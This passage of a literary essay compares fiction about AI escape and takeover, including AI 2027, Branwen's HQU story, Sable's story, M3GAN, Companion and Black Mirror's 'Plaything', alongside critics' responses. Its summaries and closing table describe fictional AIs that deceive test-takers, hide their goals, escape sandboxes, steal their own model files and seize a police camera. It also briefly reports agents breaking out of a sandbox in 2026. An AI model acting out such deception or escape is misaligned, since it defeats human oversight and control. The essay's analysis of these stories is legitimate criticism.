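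The old confinement plot survives in one place, as a test. OpenBrain's safety team tells Agent-3 that an AI rights activist has got into the building and wants to move it to an unmonitored computer. If the researchers dislike its answer, they change the model, erase its memory and try again the next day. By this point in the story, the models are clever enough to suspect such traps, although OpenBrain has removed any mention of the traps from the training data.

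AI 2027 also has a more hopeful ending, called the slowdown. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who separate old copies of Agent-4 from one another and ask each the same questions. The copies contradict one another. Isolation works here because it stops the copies from communicating.

It makes sense that a hostile AI would rather stay put if it has a long-term plan and a trusted position. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 had neither. They were much more like HQU, which escaped a leaky training environment while pursuing a score.

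### "Bad fan fiction"

Less than three weeks after the scenario appeared, Bender and Hanna (2025) went through it in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Emily Bender called it "bad fan fiction". Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, read out a comment calling it some of the worst fan fiction the listener had ever come across. The scenario came with an invitation to debate it and prizes for alternatives. Hanna said she didn't want to debate premises she thought absurd, and Bender said their purpose was to ridicule.

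They did make arguments along the way. Hanna, who has studied protest, objected to how the scenario depicts a demonstration against AI in Washington in late 2026. Its 10,000 people would be a small crowd for the city, since by her account protests against the Iraq war drew 300,000. She also thought the scenario's people had no motives of their own. The listener whose comment Hanna had read out noted that the word "union" never appears. Bender pointed out that, given the dates, the president in the story must be Donald Trump, but that nothing about him resembles Trump's way of governing. These are good criticisms of a work that aims at accuracy, because political choices decide its ending.

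Both criticized the scenario as hostile to China, which steals Agent-2 and always seems close behind. Bender thought the footnotes saying some spies might be acting under coercion only tried to cover up that hostility. The race does depend on a threatening rival, but in the worse ending China's leader offers major concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?"

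Bender also laughed at a footnote explaining that Agent-5 doesn't mind colonising space a few years late, because the delay loses it only a tiny fraction of the universe it could ever reach. She observed that the superintelligence had arrived at its writers' own opinions, a complaint close to Ted Chiang's. AI 2027 acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty about what goals an AI would have, and says it chose one hypothesis in order to be concrete. That explains why its writers picked a single hypothesis, but not why they picked one so close to their own views.

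The deepest disagreement is about whether a language model understands anything. *AI 2027* says that readers may replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", because the story would be the same. Bender replies that the difference matters, because people who know that the words are only synthetic text will treat them differently from people who believe them. She is right about Agent-5's influence over officials, which depends on their trust. But her reply doesn't help against an AI that breaks into computers, because an attack can succeed whether or not the attacker understands what it is doing. In 2022, Branwen had ended a long passage about how Clippy only fake-plans and fake-thinks with "(The deaths, however, are real.)", mocking the same objection.

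Hanna said that the numbers in *AI 2027* were made up. Lifland gave a partial answer more than a year later, in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true. If a plot has 20 independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Lifland thinks it is still useful to work through a specific version, even an unlikely one.

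*AI 2027* has also changed some of its numbers. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI at publication, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the narrower step of an AI that can do all of a company's programming was 2030.

Bender and Hanna worry less about the story's quality than about its earnestness, because people believe it and its authors want to influence policy. Arc's reviewer makes a related point about Yudkowsky, who also wrote a very long Harry Potter story. If he is the greatest living writer of fan fiction, the reviewer says, people increasingly live inside a work he helped write.

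Some readers think that stories about AI could literally bring about what they describe. A commenter on *GPT 5 writing a singularity scenario* has spent years looking for the best story about an AI takeover, and chose first Branwen's, then *AI 2027*, and then one that GPT-5 had written almost entirely. Its main character is also an AI called Sable. The commenter joked that the story might bring itself about, as happens in Branwen's story when HQU reads about Clippy. According to *AI 2027*, science fiction clichés seem to influence how real models behave.

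### Dolls, companions and a video game

Films and television of the same years mostly put the AI in somebody's home. In *M3GAN* (2023), as Hew-Low describes it, an engineer named Gemma builds a lifelike doll as a companion for her orphaned niece, Cady. Gemma's boss is so impressed that he plans to sell the doll without thinking about parental controls. M3gan's task is to protect Cady, and she takes it to include murder. Here the child has to escape from the machine, and she is helped by Bruce, an older robot that moves only when a person operates it. Hew-Low likes this ending because Bruce is only a tool.

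*Companion* (2025) is told largely from the robot's point of view. Iris believes she is Josh's girlfriend, but she is a robot he controls from an app on his phone. He has altered her settings so that she will kill a rich man whose money he wants. Iris gets hold of the phone, turns her own intelligence up to the maximum, and eventually kills Josh and drives away. The phone restricts Iris as the locked room restricts Ava, and it is a better guess at how a company would control a product that lives among its customers. The film also reverses the dependence, because Josh feels little for Iris, while her programming makes her love him.

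"Plaything", an April 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, is still recognisably about a confined AI and its keeper. In 1994, a young games reviewer steals an unreleased video game because he believes the creatures in it are alive. He keeps them on computers in his flat for forty years, gives them ever more powerful machines, and kills a man who has tortured them for fun. When the police arrest him, he draws a symbol and holds it up to the camera in the interview room. The camera is connected to the state's central computer, and the creatures use the symbol to take it over.

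Like the guards in older stories, the reviewer is lonely and devoted, but nobody appointed him and he wants the creatures to get out. The police could have stopped him, but they didn't know they were guarding anything. The creatures are also unusual for a fictional AI of 2025 because no company connected them to anything, and the writer, Charlie Brooker, needed a game from 1994 to make that believable.

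### Which parts the stories kept

The table sets these works beside one another. For *AI 2027* it follows the ending in which the race continues.

| Work | Where the AI is at the start | Who could stop it | What persuasion does | What dependence does | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Her* (2013) | On its buyers' computers and phones | Nobody tries | Wins Theodore's love, with no apparent plan | Makes him panic when Samantha is offline | All the operating systems leave together |
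| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | In a training run with live internet access | A researcher, who is asleep | Distracts and discredits investigators after the escape | Almost nothing | It hacks its way out through a web form |
| *M3GAN* (2023) | In the home of the engineer who built it | The engineer | Wins over a child and an executive | Makes the child hard to separate from the doll | The child escapes from the doll |
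| *AI 2027* (2025) | Inside the company, with weaker models on sale | A committee, which votes 6–4 to go on | Confirms what officials already believe | Makes officials unwilling to lose it | The AI stays, but spies steal an earlier model |
| Sable's story (2025) | In an overnight test without internet access | Engineers, who like the results | Reassures the engineers, then recruits users | Makes patients need it for their cures | The company sells it, and it steals its own file |
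| *Companion* (2025) | With its owner, who controls it by phone | The owner | Very little | Keeps the robot loyal to its owner | It takes the phone and drives away |
| "Plaything" (2025) | On a reviewer's home computer | The reviewer, who is on its side | Wins his devotion | Keeps him caring for it for decades | It gets out through a police camera |

Some of these stories still confine the AI. Sable spends a night in something like a room, HQU has a sandbox with a large hole in it, and the creatures in "Plaything" spend decades in a flat. Except in "Plaything", the confinement lasts only for a test or a training run, and the company means to sell the result. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for confining Sable suggests that confinement is still useful to a storyteller who wants the AI's success to look difficult.

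None of the seven works keeps the scene in which an AI talks a reluctant guard into releasing it. Some of the AIs don't need release, HQU uses a web form, Sable does well in a test, and the reviewer in "Plaything" doesn't need persuading. Most of the works still include persuasion, but its purpose is to keep people loyal or stop them from noticing a danger, and its targets are often large groups or officials.

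Dependence is less common in these stories than one might expect. It is central to *Her* and *AI 2027*, and it determines what happens later in Sable's story, but Branwen's story works well with almost none. Escape has lasted better than the confined setting. *AI 2027* is the only one in which a hostile AI gives up on escaping, and it does so because staying is the better strategy.

Nearly all of these stories involve secrecy, which is a bigger change from confinement fiction than the absence of a locked room. Caleb, in *Ex Machina*, knows from the start that Ava is an AI under test, and Yudkowsky's guards knew exactly what their opponent wanted. The MoogleBook researcher doesn't know that he has created anything unusual, Galvanic's engineers think the test went well, and Iris doesn't know that she is a robot. Most of the newer stories are about people who have no warning, or have one they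 can explain away, whereas the older ones were about whether a person who knew he was dealing with a confined AI could hold out.

Seven works are a small sample, and the three written accounts come from people who know one another's arguments. Yudkowsky influenced much of the circle that includes Branwen and several of *AI 2027*'s authors, so their agreement about hidden goals and careless companies is not independent evidence of what fiction in general has kept. The films, which come from outside that circle, also keep the theme of secrecy, but they focus more on who owns the machine. In all of them except *Her*, the AI has either a body or a devoted human to act for it.
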